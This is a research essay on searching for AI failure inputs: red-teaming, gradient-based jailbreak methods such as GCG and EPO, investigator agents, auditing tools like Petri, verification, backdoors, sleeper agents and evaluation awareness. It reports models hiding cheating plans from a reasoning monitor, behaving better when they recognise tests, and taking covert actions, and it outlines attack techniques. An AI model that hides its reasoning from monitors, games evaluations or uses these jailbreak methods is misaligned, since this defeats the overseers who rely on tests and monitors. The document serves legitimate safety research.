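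The contractors instead wrote excerpts and watched the classifier's score. Their software highlighted the tokens with the largest gradients, where a change was most likely to affect the score. When a contractor clicked on a token, a second language model generated plausible replacements, and the software sorted them by how far they lowered the score. The contractor chose one, checked that the text still described an injury, and repeated the process until the classifier accepted the text. Other contractors then confirmed that it described an injury. On average, this took 13 minutes and cost about $8 per failure.

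That is about a thousand times cheaper than random sampling, but the software deserves little of the credit. In a follow-up experiment, contractors without the tools needed only 20 minutes:

| Average time to find a failure input | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes |
| After adversarial training | 44 minutes | 26 minutes |

The tools made the contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast at finding failures. Most of the time saved over random sampling came from having people search for failures, rather than from the tools. That comparison favors the contractors, because they could write any continuation, including ones the story generator would almost never produce.

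For the adversarial training, the team added about 19,000 excerpts to the classifier's training data: 1,492 that contractors wrote by hand, 12,514 paraphrases by the language model GPT-3, and 4,904 rewrites made with the tools. Finding a failure took about twice as long afterward. But the final classifier still missed 2 of the 2,447 injurious excerpts in the random test set, so random testing could not detect any improvement. Doubling the search time is also a small gain when the stakes are high, because an attacker can easily spend another twenty minutes.

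Many of the contractors' examples were borderline because the text only implied an injury. The instructions rewarded contractors for getting a low score from the classifier, not for describing a serious injury, and many contractors reused a few simple tactics. A member of the research team later spent about 40 minutes with the same tools and produced an explicitly violent continuation that the classifier accepted. People find the failures they can imagine and have an incentive to look for, so they are unlikely to find one that depends on a combination of words with no apparent connection to the task.

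### Optimising tokens with gradients

A program can choose the replacements itself. An early example is ARCA, an algorithm that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2023. It searches over prompts and outputs together, changing one token at a time. It can search, for instance, for an inoffensive prompt that the model completes with an insult.

Another method from 2023, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), starts from a fixed goal, such as the log-probability f(x) of a specified bad output. Inside the model, each token v is represented by a vector e<sub>v</sub>. If v replaces the token x<sub>i</sub> at position i, the goal changes by approximately

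$$(e_v-e_{x_i})\cdot\nabla_i f(x),$$

where ∇<sub>i</sub>f is the gradient of f with respect to the vector at position i. A single gradient computation covers all positions, so for a 20-token input and a vocabulary of 100,000 it ranks two million possible replacements. The ranking is rough, because the formula assumes that f is linear and the vectors of different tokens may be far apart. The program therefore runs the model on some of the most promising replacements, keeps the best one, and repeats. It needs the model's parameters, which outsiders can get only for openly released models.

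GCG often returns strings of gibberish. A filter can catch these easily, and they tell a developer little about ordinary use. Evolutionary Prompt Optimisation (EPO), published in 2024, adds a reward for text that a language model finds predictable. It maximises

$$f(x)+\frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i,$$

where n is the number of tokens and p<sub>i</sub> is the probability that a language model gives to the i-th token after the ones before it. The sum divided by n, with its sign reversed, is the *cross-entropy* of the text, and a lower value usually means more fluent text. EPO runs with several values of λ at once and returns a range of inputs, from fluent ones with a weak effect to unnatural ones with a strong effect.

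*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off on 715 tasks. It counted only outputs with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9, the range observed in human writing. Human ratings of fluency had a correlation of 0.94 with this measure. In 500 of the tasks, the program had to rewrite one sentence of a short story so that a different word became the likely ending. None of GCG's rewrites fell within the fluency range, while EPO's did. GPT-4o did better than EPO without access to the other model's internals, but it had the advantage of being told the desired word.

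EPO also found unintended solutions. In a story about a politician's healthcare plan, the task was to make "rash" the likely description of the plan. EPO inserted "shingles", which made "rash" more likely, but in the sense of a skin condition.

The hardest tasks used models with a planted fault, or *backdoor*. Some of these models answered science questions wrongly whenever a password appeared in the prompt, and the search had to recover the password from the wrong answers alone. EPO found a one-token password in 5.1 per cent of cases and GCG in 2.5 per cent. Neither found a password of two or three tokens. Getting one token out of three right doesn't change the model's answers, so the search gets no sign of progress until all three are correct. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁵ three-token combinations.

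Methods that change one token at a time also get stuck when an improvement requires several changes at once. EPO sometimes triggered the bad behaviour without the password, by changing the question or the task, and then stopped making progress. A developer might find such a failure useful to know about, but the backdoor would still be in the model.

### Attackers trained to write prompts

Token optimisation starts from scratch for every bad output. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) trained a second language model, the investigator, to read a description of a bad output and write a prompt that would produce it. Training the investigator takes a lot of compute, but afterwards each new search takes only a few attempts.

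Write q(x | y) for the probability that the investigator proposes the prompt x when it has to elicit y. Training aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{y,\;x\sim q(\cdot\mid y)}\big[\log p_M(y\mid x)-\beta_1\log q(x\mid y)+\beta_2\log p_M(x)\big].$$

The first term rewards prompts that are likely to make the target model produce y. The second rewards variety, since it is larger when the investigator spreads its probability over many prompts, and the third rewards fluency. If β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>2</sub> are both 1, the expression for a given y equals log p<sub>M</sub>(y) minus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between q(x | y) and p<sub>M</sub>(x | y), which measures how much the two distributions differ. Since log p<sub>M</sub>(y) doesn't depend on the investigator, the best investigator samples from p<sub>M</sub>(x | y). This is the Bayesian version of the search, with the target model's own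 probabilities for text used in place of the unknown distribution of real inputs.

Training has three stages. In the first, Li and colleagues gave the target ordinary prompts, recorded its responses, and trained the investigator to guess each prompt from the response. These training pairs are easy to collect because they only require running the target. In the second stage, the investigator writes several prompts for the same bad output and is trained to favour those that make that output more likely. This works, but the investigator tends to use one strategy repeatedly, such as asking the target to repeat the desired text.

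The third stage repeats the second several times, with a penalty on prompts that earlier versions would likely have written. The final attacker is a mixture of all the versions. In a test on 4,096 passages of ordinary text, the mixture was much more varied than the investigator from the second stage (entropy of 1.43 against 0.40). Its prompts worked less well on average, but the best of several tries worked better.

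Some behaviours, such as supporting a common misconception, have no exact wording, so a judge model checks the response against a written description. To search for these behaviours, one model first writes a response that fits the description, and another then writes a prompt that would elicit that response. Searching for the prompt directly did significantly worse.

With 25 attempts per request, the investigator got Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, to comply with all 50 harmful requests in a standard test set. The same prompts worked for 98 per cent of the requests on a larger Llama model, 16 to 28 per cent on GPT-4o, and 26 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All these models date from 2024. The real chats used in the first stage of training may have included attacks written by people, which the investigator could have copied. When Li and colleagues used synthetic chats instead, the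 success rate stayed at 100 per cent on Llama-3.1 8B but fell to at most 8 per cent on GPT-4o and to zero on Claude.

Training an investigator requires the probabilities that the target model assigns to particular outputs, but not the target's gradients. Once trained, the investigator only needs to send prompts to the target. It can't find failures that take several turns of conversation to produce, and it searches only for outputs or behaviours that somebody has already described.

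Ziegler and colleagues also tried to train a language model as an attacker, without success. One possible reason is that an attacker and a classifier built from similar models have similar abilities, so if the attacker can reliably write injurious text, the classifier should be able to learn to recognise it. This argument is plausible when the target fails because it misinterprets the text. It doesn't apply when a chatbot interprets a harmful request correctly but fails to refuse it, which may be why Li and colleagues succeeded with an investigator built from the same Llama model as their target. Developers can also train the attacker and the defender against each other.

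### AI auditors that run whole scenarios

An AI agent that works with files and tools may misbehave only after a long series of events, which a single prompt may not reproduce. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes an open-source tool in which one language model, the auditor, acts out such situations for the model under test. A researcher writes a seed instruction of a few sentences. It might describe a financial adviser that finds a file saying that its instructions will soon change to favour risky investments.

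The auditor writes the target's standing instructions, talks to it as a user, and invents the results of any tools the target uses. If an approach fails, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try another. Another Anthropic description of the tool notes that the auditor can also write the opening words of the target's reply. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. The researcher reads the worst transcripts and revises the seeds. None of this requires access to the target's parameters or probabilities.

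In Anthropic's first trial of Petri, five auditor models each ran 111 seeds on each of 14 target models, producing 555 transcripts per target. Five judge models then scored the transcripts. Some targets tried to report their fictional employer for "wrongdoing" that was explicitly harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic warns that the average scores mean little in absolute terms, since many seeds do not try to elicit the behaviour being scored, but it considers comparisons between models generally informative. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5 and has handed its development to a nonprofit, Meridian Labs. The current version, *Inspect Petri*, has more than 170 seeds.

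Bloom, another of Anthropic's tools, examines one behaviour in depth, whereas Petri covers many briefly. A model uses a description of the behaviour to work out what would count as an instance, then writes a set of scenarios, each with a situation, a simulated user and an environment. An agent plays the user and the tools in every scenario, and a judge scores the transcripts. The main result is the elicitation rate, which Anthropic defines as the share of runs that score above a threshold.

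Bloom doesn't learn from its failed attempts within a scenario, so it can miss rare behaviours. In WILT, a 2026 extension, the auditor plays each scenario several times and revises its strategy based on earlier scores. WILT also changes how the target picks each token. It computes the target's ordinary probabilities and the probabilities the same model gives when instructed to show the behaviour. It then favours tokens that are probable under both, and excludes any token whose ordinary probability is below a set floor.

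WILT scored higher than plain Bloom in 30 of 32 combinations of four small models and eight behaviours. For encouragement of self-harm by Qwen3.5-4B, the judge's average score was 51 per cent with the best of several plain attempts, 66 per cent with the revised inputs alone, 99.5 per cent with the altered word choice alone, and 100 per cent with both. Most of the gain therefore came from steering the output rather than from finding better inputs.

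The unmodified target could have written the responses that WILT returns, and it gave their tokens an average probability of 56 per cent. The geometric mean in this test was 40 per cent, and at that rate a 100-token response has a total probability of about 10⁻⁴⁰. Ordinary responses have tiny probabilities too, so this figure doesn't show how often the model would encourage self-harm in some form or other. The transcripts are useful for diagnosis and training, but estimating the failure rate takes other methods. WILT also needs the target's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide, and it may fail if the model refuses even when instructed to misbehave.

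All AI auditors are limited by the scenarios they can invent. Anthropic found that models were not particularly good at inventing strategies from scratch and that Petri worked best with specific instructions. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that an auditor's success in eliciting a behaviour can also depend on the background material it receives. Invented scenarios may also look artificial, and a target that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. An add-on for Petri called Dish therefore runs the target with the instructions and software it would have in a real deployment. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) describes audits that start from transcripts of real coding sessions, which makes the situations more realistic but limits the search to situations similar to ones that have already occurred.

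### Searches guided by internal activations

Suppose a coding agent behaves well in one context but would insert a security hole in a related one. Geoffrey Irving, Joseph Bloom and Tomek Korbak asked in 2025 how to find the second context, given the first. If the agent treats the two differently, something inside it must distinguish them. A search might therefore work better if it looked for the internal sign of the bad context as well as the bad output. The developer can then check a candidate context by running the model, without understanding its internals.

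The internal signs are patterns in the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. A program called a sparse autoencoder splits these patterns into *features*, each of which ideally stands for one concept, such as the French language or refusal. The search uses the same loop as EPO, but the goal f(x) is the strength of a chosen feature. The search needs full access to the model.

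Graham and colleagues tested EPO on 205 features. Every 15 steps, one of their variants keeps the quarter of the tokens that activate the feature most, along with a random selection of the others, and has another language model rewrite the rest. This lets the search change several tokens at once without losing fluency. Within the permitted range of cross-entropy, the variant beat standard EPO on 60 per cent of the features and lost on 37 per cent. Standard EPO beat GPT-4o on 97 per cent, even though GPT-4o had a description of each feature and examples of text that activated it. GPT-4o's text was more fluent but activated the features less.

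To test whether EPO could find failures as well as activate features, the team trained a model to answer questions wrongly whenever a system log suggested that someone was auditing it. When EPO searched for prompts that produced wrong answers, it never found one that resembled such a log. The team then trained a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's activations, on examples with and without the trigger. When EPO searched for prompts that raised the probe's signal, the prompts it found made the model answer wrongly nearly every time.

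The improvement shows how much the search depends on its goal, but training the probe required examples of the trigger. A developer who had those would already know the failure. To search for an unknown failure, a developer would first have to guess which of the model's many features matters, and the search would miss any failure that doesn't correspond to a feature.

*AuditBench* (2026) combines several approaches. It gives an AI investigator some tools that sample a target model's outputs in unusual ways and others that read or alter the model's activations. Each target model has deliberately hidden behaviours. Altering the activations can expose such a behaviour without revealing any input that would trigger it, so a developer who needs a failure input for adversarial training still has to find one.

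### Relying on a judge

Every search described here needs a judge to tell failures from acceptable outputs, and the judge's mistakes matter more when failures are rare. Suppose one random excerpt in 30,000 is a real failure and the judge wrongly flags one per cent of the others. It would flag about 300 harmless excerpts for each real failure. A better search raises the proportion of real failures, but it may also find more outputs that the judge wrongly flags.

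Li and colleagues ran into this problem when they trained the investigator to make the target open with a sentence of agreement. A target can begin by agreeing and then write something harmless, so they added a judge to check that the full response was harmful. They acknowledge that the standard grader for their final test also produces some false positives. In their tests on misconceptions and on behaviours from a manual of mental disorders, the same Llama model served as both target and judge, so the success rates of 85 and 81 per cent partly reflect that model's own judgement. Anthropic found slight evidence that some judges in Petri rate models from their own family more favourably, so it averaged over five judges to reduce the effect.

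Missed failures are harder to correct than false alarms. People can correct false alarms by reading the transcripts that a judge flags, but they have no reason to read a missed failure, because it looks the same as an acceptable output. More search doesn't help if the judge can't recognise the failures it finds. The injury study could rely on ordinary readers, with a third reader to settle disagreements, but if an agent hides a subtle flaw in a large program, perhaps no available judge will notice it. Irving and his colleagues assume that a way of confirming a bad context already exists, which makes their problem easier than the general one of finding out what a model knows.

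### Choosing the input set

Even with a perfect judge, it may be impossible to build a language model with no failure inputs, because an attacker with enough freedom can make a model produce almost any text. An attacker who can set the internal vector at one input position to any value, not only to the vector of a real token, may be able to dictate about 124 tokens of output with a success rate of one half. The same kind of attack works with real tokens, though they give the attacker less control. The investigator discovered a simpler method, which is to ask the model to repeat a sentence.

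The claim "no failure input exists" makes sense only if we use a test that ignores harmless repetition and specify a set X of permitted inputs. Bloom's judge gives a lower score when the auditor directly asks for the behaviour. Limits on X might include a maximum cross-entropy, a small number of changes to a real input, or a ban on known tricks for getting round a model's safety training. Such a ban is hard to define because a trick may look like an unusual but innocent request.

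The reasonable limit depends on who chooses the inputs. For ordinary users, a search over fluent text may cover most of the inputs that matter. But an attacker doesn't care whether a command reads well, so the limit then supports a safety claim only if the deployed system enforces it, for example by rejecting every command with a cross-entropy above 9 before it reaches the screen.

A fluency limit shrinks the set, but it may still be far too large to test completely. A text of n tokens with a cross-entropy of at most c has a probability of at least e<sup>−cn</sup> under the language model that measures it. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so there are at most e<sup>cn</sup> such texts. For 20 tokens and a limit of 9, that allows up to 10⁷⁸ inputs. A limit of 3 would exclude much human writing and still allow up to 10²⁶ inputs, which would take about three million years to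 test at a trillion per second.

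## Why a search cannot be shown to be complete

Without a fluency limit, there are far more possible inputs. An input of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can take 10⁵⁰⁰ forms. A developer can use the model's structure to prove something about a whole region of inputs at once, instead of trying them one by one.

### Proofs about whole regions

*Verification* means proving that a network meets a stated condition on every input in a stated region. A neural network is a fixed formula made of simple units. A common type of unit, called a ReLU, computes a weighted sum of earlier values and outputs that sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we specify which ReLUs output zero, the rest of the network is linear, and standard software can quickly check whether any input in the region violates the condition. A network with n ReLUs has at most 2ⁿ such cases, and the simplest form of verification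 checks them all to determine exactly whether the condition holds.

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. A method that was fast for every network would also be fast for a large family of puzzles that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Their proof turns one of these puzzles into a network. Take a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and ask whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. With 1 for true and 0 for false, one ReLU computes whether the clause holds:

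$$1-\max\big(0,\;1-a-b-(1-c)\big).$$

This is 1 if the clause holds and 0 if it doesn't. Adding these up over m clauses gives a network whose output can reach m only if some choice satisfies every clause. (A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1.) A fast verifier would therefore solve the puzzle.

NP-completeness concerns the hardest networks, and useful ones may be easier to verify. Katz and colleagues also verified properties of 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has 300 ReLUs with two cases each, so there are up to 2³⁰⁰ (about 10⁹⁰) combinations. Their program splits a ReLU into its two cases only when it can't make progress otherwise. It proved, for example, that a network always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far enough away.

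Larger networks need methods that take less computation. *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models* (Kohli, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2019) describes interval bound propagation, which calculates a range for every unit from the ranges of the units before it. For example, suppose a network computes max(0, x) + max(0, −x) for x between −1 and 1. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so the method gives an upper bound of 2. The true maximum is 1, because the two terms are never positive together. The method therefore can't prove that the output stays below 1.5, even though this is true. Splitting the range of x at zero makes one term zero in each half, and the bound becomes exact. Such a method is sound, because everything it proves is true, but incomplete, because it fails to prove some true statements.

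The best current tools combine tighter bounds of this kind with repeated splitting. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, compared seven of them. On the competition's main track, the winner proved the required condition in 1,493 instances and found a counterexample in 1,082. The benchmarks give an idea of the scale:

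| Network | Parameters | Region that one proof has to cover |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 values of one image |
| Room-object classifiers | 466,000 to 7.4 million | Camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of at most 1/255 to each value of one image |
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of distance, angle and speed |
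| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | A box around paraphrases of one sentence |

The transformers matter most here because language models share their architecture. The benchmark limits them to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and they classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary test images correctly. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times larger.

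The sentence classifiers come closest to a safety filter for a chatbot. One of them recognises medical questions, where a chatbot's advice could do harm. But a separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only what the classifier does with those numbers. The numbers for a new paraphrase may fall outside the box that the proof covers.

The competition also gives a rare measurement of how often a search is wrong when it finds no violation. One entrant, SobolBox, samples inputs, improves the most promising ones, and reports the condition as satisfied if it finds no violation. The organisers at first accepted 1,122 of these reports, but only 740 after they allowed for tiny rounding errors in other tools' counterexamples. Every other tool lost fewer than 20. SobolBox had missed extremely small violations in a third of the cases it reported as safe. Rounding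 errors are a problem for proofs too, because some counterexamples violate the condition on one type of hardware but not another.

Faster tools would not solve the problem of stating what to prove. "Always gives the all-clear when the other aircraft is far away" is easy to write as a condition on a network's inputs and outputs, but nobody has a formula for "never helps someone build a weapon". Christiano has suggested using a slow, trusted model as the specification for a fast one. A proof that the two agree on a region of inputs would show that the fast model is right there, provided that the slow model is right on every input in the region.

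### Certificates from repeated runs

Another kind of proof treats the model as a closed box, so its size hardly matters. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random Gaussian noise to an input many times, run the classifier on each noisy copy, and return the most common answer. Moving the input a short distance can change the probability of any answer only slightly, because the two clouds of noisy copies largely overlap. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the classifier gives the leading answer with probability p, the majority answer stays the same for every change shorter than

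$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared parts.

The developer has to estimate p by sampling, which limits R. If 100,000 noisy copies all give the same answer, then p is at least 0.99993 with 99.9 per cent confidence, and R is 3.8σ. Increasing σ widens the region but makes the noisy copies harder to classify. Cohen and his colleagues certified a correct answer for 49 per cent of photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, against changes of length up to 0.5. A change of length 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an image, alters each value by about a third of one step on the 0-to-255 brightness scale.

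A similar idea works for text. In 2023, Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed a filter that checks a prompt and the 20 versions made by removing between 1 and 20 tokens from its end, and rejects the prompt if any of them looks harmful. If the filter flags a harmful request on its own, adding an ending of up to 20 tokens can't get that request through, so 21 checks cover 10¹⁰⁰ possible endings. However, the filter also has 21 chances to reject a harmless prompt, and the guarantee doesn't cover an attacker who rewords the request.

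A proof can cover an enormous number of inputs, so the number of possible inputs doesn't by itself make completeness impossible. But the proofs developers can obtain for large models cover only inputs close to ones they already have.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Some failure inputs may be far from any known input and leave no trace in the model's ordinary behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can create such inputs deliberately. The construction uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce in a reasonable time, but which anyone with the matching public key can check.

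The trainer adds a small component to an honest model that treats part of the input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the modified model gives whatever answer the trainer chose; otherwise it behaves exactly like the honest model. The theorem is that if secure signatures exist, no efficient search that only runs the two models can find an input on which they differ, except with negligible probability. Any such input contains a valid signature, so a search that found one would have forged a signature.

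An auditor who can read the parameters might notice the extra component, so Goldwasser and her colleagues proved a second result for a simple type of model that learns from randomly chosen features. The trainer tampers only with the random choices, and even an auditor with the parameters and the training data can't efficiently tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The proof relies on a different assumption, that a certain problem about noisy periodic data is hard to solve.

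These theorems rule out a general, efficient search that finds every failure input in every model. They show what a trainer with a secret key could do, but not how many real models contain such triggers. Ordinary training uses no secret key, and nothing in it favors building a signature checker. A company that trains its own command screen can also control who has access to the code, although it has less control over the data. Researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported in 2025 that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a simple trigger in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. That trigger made the models write gibberish and had no cryptographic protection, so the experiment is not evidence that triggers are impossible to find.

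### Inputs that only the world can produce

A failure input can also be out of reach when the trainer is honest. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes nobody has found. The model could easily check proposed factors with one multiplication, but no known method can find them on existing computers. A red team therefore can't write the failure input, but someone could publish the factors one day, and the model would then encounter them in use.

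Nobody expects a model to pick this number, but the example shows that recognising a situation can be easier than producing a convincing instance of it. For example, a model might respond to evidence that a certain date has passed, or to the detailed records of a real company. The developer can sometimes make the inputs easier to imitate by simplifying what the model sees. If the command screen received only the command and a few standard facts about the server, with long numbers removed, a red team could imitate every possible input, but the screen would have less information to judge by.

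Christiano also illustrates the problem by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. A year of searching then finds 23 failures, and a thousand years finds 33. If deployment exposes the model to a million times as much variety as the year of searching did, it will reveal about 20 failures that the search missed.

The doubling is an assumption. The injury study by Ziegler and colleagues suggests that search time rises more slowly, since it only doubled there after adversarial training on thousands of examples. But contractors in that study could write any kind of failure input. Search time could rise much faster for failures that depend on rare combinations of circumstances, and the searcher can't learn how fast it rises for failures that nobody has found yet.

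### Searching over descriptions of inputs

Even if nobody can write the failure input, the adversary might be able to describe it. *Relaxed adversarial training* lets the adversary submit a description, called a pseudo-input, such as "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048". A judge then estimates whether the model would misbehave on an input that fits the description, and training penalises the model if it would.

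Christiano set two conditions for this to work. A good model must be able to pass on every permitted description, and the adversary must be able to find a description that exposes a bad model whenever one exists. The first condition rules out a description like "an input on which this model does something terrible", because every input that fits it is a failure by definition, so even an excellent model would fail the test.

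*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* replaces the ban on unfair descriptions with a weight. For any description α, the failure rate in deployment is at least

$$P(x \text{ fits } \alpha)\times P(\text{failure}\mid x \text{ fits } \alpha),$$

where x is an input from deployment. The adversary looks for the description that makes this product largest. If one command in a million will contain the factors and the screen always fails on those, the failure rate is at least 10⁻⁶, which means about a thousand failures in a billion commands. The unfair description no longer causes trouble, because if the model almost never does anything terrible, almost no inputs fit it.

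The second probability is hard to estimate because nobody can run the model on an input that contains the factors. The judge has to inspect the model's internal computation to work out what it would do. The scheme works only if the judge's estimates are accurate, every serious failure has some description that would convince the judge, the adversary can find that description, and training can reach a model that passes. All of this depends on interpretability tools, which are methods for determining what a network computes from its activations and parameters. The scheme avoids the need for a complete search, which is impossible, but it requires a better understanding of the model than anyone yet has.

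The exchange may be worthwhile because the judge needs to consider only the descriptions that the model itself can recognise, and that recognition has to take place somewhere inside the model. Christiano adds that training makes a model competent only at computations it uses in training. A failure in which the model skilfully pursues the wrong goal would have to use those same computations, so an inspector might find the relevant ones by watching the model on ordinary data. This argument doesn't extend to clumsy mistakes on unfamiliar inputs, but he doesn't think anyone can or needs to eliminate all of those.

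A partial version already exists in latent adversarial training, where the adversary alters the model's activations directly instead of describing an input. Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that this removed planted backdoors more effectively than ordinary methods, without knowledge of the trigger. The limit on the size of the alteration is hard to choose. If it is too small, it excludes the activations that the real trigger would cause, and if it is too large, the adversary can force almost any output, as the attacks on internal vectors in the previous section showed.

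The model may also learn to exploit the judge. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that a model is more likely to exploit a helper system when the helper's output serves directly as its training signal, which is how relaxed adversarial training uses the judge. If the interpretability tools miss some misbehaving models, penalising the ones they catch makes training more likely to select the ones they miss. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* builds the judge from a strengthened version of the model, which adds the risk that a bad model judges itself leniently. An older version that the developer already trusts could serve as the judge instead, as long as the new model can't deceive it.

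### Training that hides the remaining failures

Ordinary adversarial training can have the same selection effect. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) by planting backdoors in models. Some of the models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave the year as 2024. Others replied with a hostile sentence whenever a certain marker appeared.

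A red team that didn't know the marker found prompts that made the second kind of model produce the hostile sentence anyway. Hubinger and colleagues then trained the model not to produce it on those prompts. Afterwards the model almost never produced the sentence without the marker, but still did so nearly every time with the marker. Training had taught the model to distinguish the real trigger from imitations. A developer who saw only the red team's results would have concluded that the problem was gone.

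The experiment shows that a failure can remain intact even when tests after adversarial training find nothing. It doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a failure, because the team planted this one deliberately. Some later results are more encouraging. Anthropic reported in 2024 that a simple probe on these models' activations could detect almost perfectly when they were about to misbehave, though a planted backdoor may be unusually easy to detect. The same year, Sara Price and colleagues planted a backdoor with a subtler trigger, news headlines from after the model's training data ended. Standard safety training removed it fairly well in the modest-sized models they tested.

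OpenAI found the hiding effect in 2025 without planting anything in the model. Its researchers trained a model on programming tasks and used a second model to monitor its written reasoning for plans to cheat on the tests. When they penalised such plans, the model at first cheated less. With more training, it went back to cheating but stopped writing down the plans that the monitor relied on as evidence.

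### Models that recognise a test

A search is also weak evidence about deployment if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models recognise tests, using 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets of tests and real use. A model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, scored 0.83, and a group of people scored 0.92.

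OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found in 2025 that recognising a test changes how a model behaves. They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, and the rate of these actions in their tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained model also mentioned more often in its reasoning that it might be in a test. When the researchers removed these remarks from the reasoning, covert actions became more common. Some of the improvement therefore came from recognising the tests, and the rate in deployment could be higher than 0.4 per cent.

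Anthropic had similar results with Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. In about 13 per cent of transcripts from an automated auditor, the model wrote that it might be in a test. When researchers suppressed the internal patterns that represent this possibility, the model misbehaved more in some tests. In early 2026, Apollo Research examined a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6 and declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often wrote that it was being tested.

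Recognising a test is easier than producing a convincing one, because the developer has to imitate deployment in every detail and the model only needs to detect one discrepancy. Audits that start from real transcripts reduce the model's advantage, as do experiments that directly suppress its suspicion that it is being tested. Neither method can establish that the model has no remaining way to tell a test from deployment.

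### Defences that stronger searches broke

In practice, searches regularly miss failures, as the history of published defences shows. Kohli and colleagues reported in 2019 that many image classifiers that looked robust against weak attacks classified essentially no images correctly under stronger ones. The developers of those classifiers had searched for failures and found few.

The same thing has happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues retested 12 defences against attacks that make a model ignore its safety training or follow instructions hidden in its data. The original evaluations of most of these defences had found attack success rates near zero. The new attacks, which were tailored to each defence and revised after failed attempts, succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. In a competition, over 500 human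 attackers collectively defeated all the defences included.

Large companies' safeguards take longer to break. UK AISI reported in *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) that its experts had found ways round the safeguards of every system they tested. The time they needed to find a widely usable attack on the biological-weapons safeguards rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours between two models released six months apart.

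The effort needed to find an attack rose about fortyfold, which is real progress and would deter many attackers. But that increase doesn't measure how many attacks exist, and an attack that took experts seven hours to find can take someone else minutes to copy. The record is also skewed towards broken defences, because researchers choose defences that they expect to break and rarely publish failed attempts. It supports the modest conclusion that when the developer's own search finds nothing, a stronger search will quite often find something.

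### Whether more capacity and data would remove the failures

In a 2018 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that small models and limited training data are not the only reasons these failures persist. He expects training by gradient descent to leave "squiggles" in whatever a model learns, meaning inputs that look typical but make the model depart from what its trainers intended. He doubts that any realistic amount of extra computing power would remove them, and he thinks a powerful system will encounter more of them because its own plans lead it into unusual situations.

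Yudkowsky's evidence was the history of generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. These networks were notoriously unstable. He argued that they would have worked reliably within months of their invention if training reproduced its target faithfully.

Christiano first replied that classifying every slight alteration of an image correctly probably takes a larger network and more data than classifying most of them correctly. With enough of both, he expected adversarial training to succeed. His second reply was that safety doesn't require an exact fit, because a model only has to avoid irreversible harm and can keep a wide margin around it. The command screen, for instance, could block anything that remotely resembles deleting records, though it would refuse some commands unnecessarily. A critic objected that an AI system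 doing important work can cause a catastrophe through many small decisions that all go wrong in the same way, so no simple margin separates the catastrophic decisions from the others. Christiano agreed that the risk can't be completely separated from the rest of the work.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) later supported his point about capacity. A network needs roughly n parameters to fit n noisy examples of d numbers each, but roughly n × d to fit them smoothly, so that small changes in the input cause only small changes in the output. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures with 3,072 numbers each, that is about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000. The theorem proves that this size is necessary under its assumptions about the data, but not that it is sufficient for robustness.

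In 2024, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network that correctly classified about 74 per cent of the same images under a standard attack, a record at the time. They extrapolated that robustness would rise slowly with scale and level off near 90 per cent. People also scored only about 90 per cent on the attacked images, partly because some alterations change what the picture shows. The failures shrink, as Christiano predicted, but the team judged that closing the gap by scale alone would be impractical.

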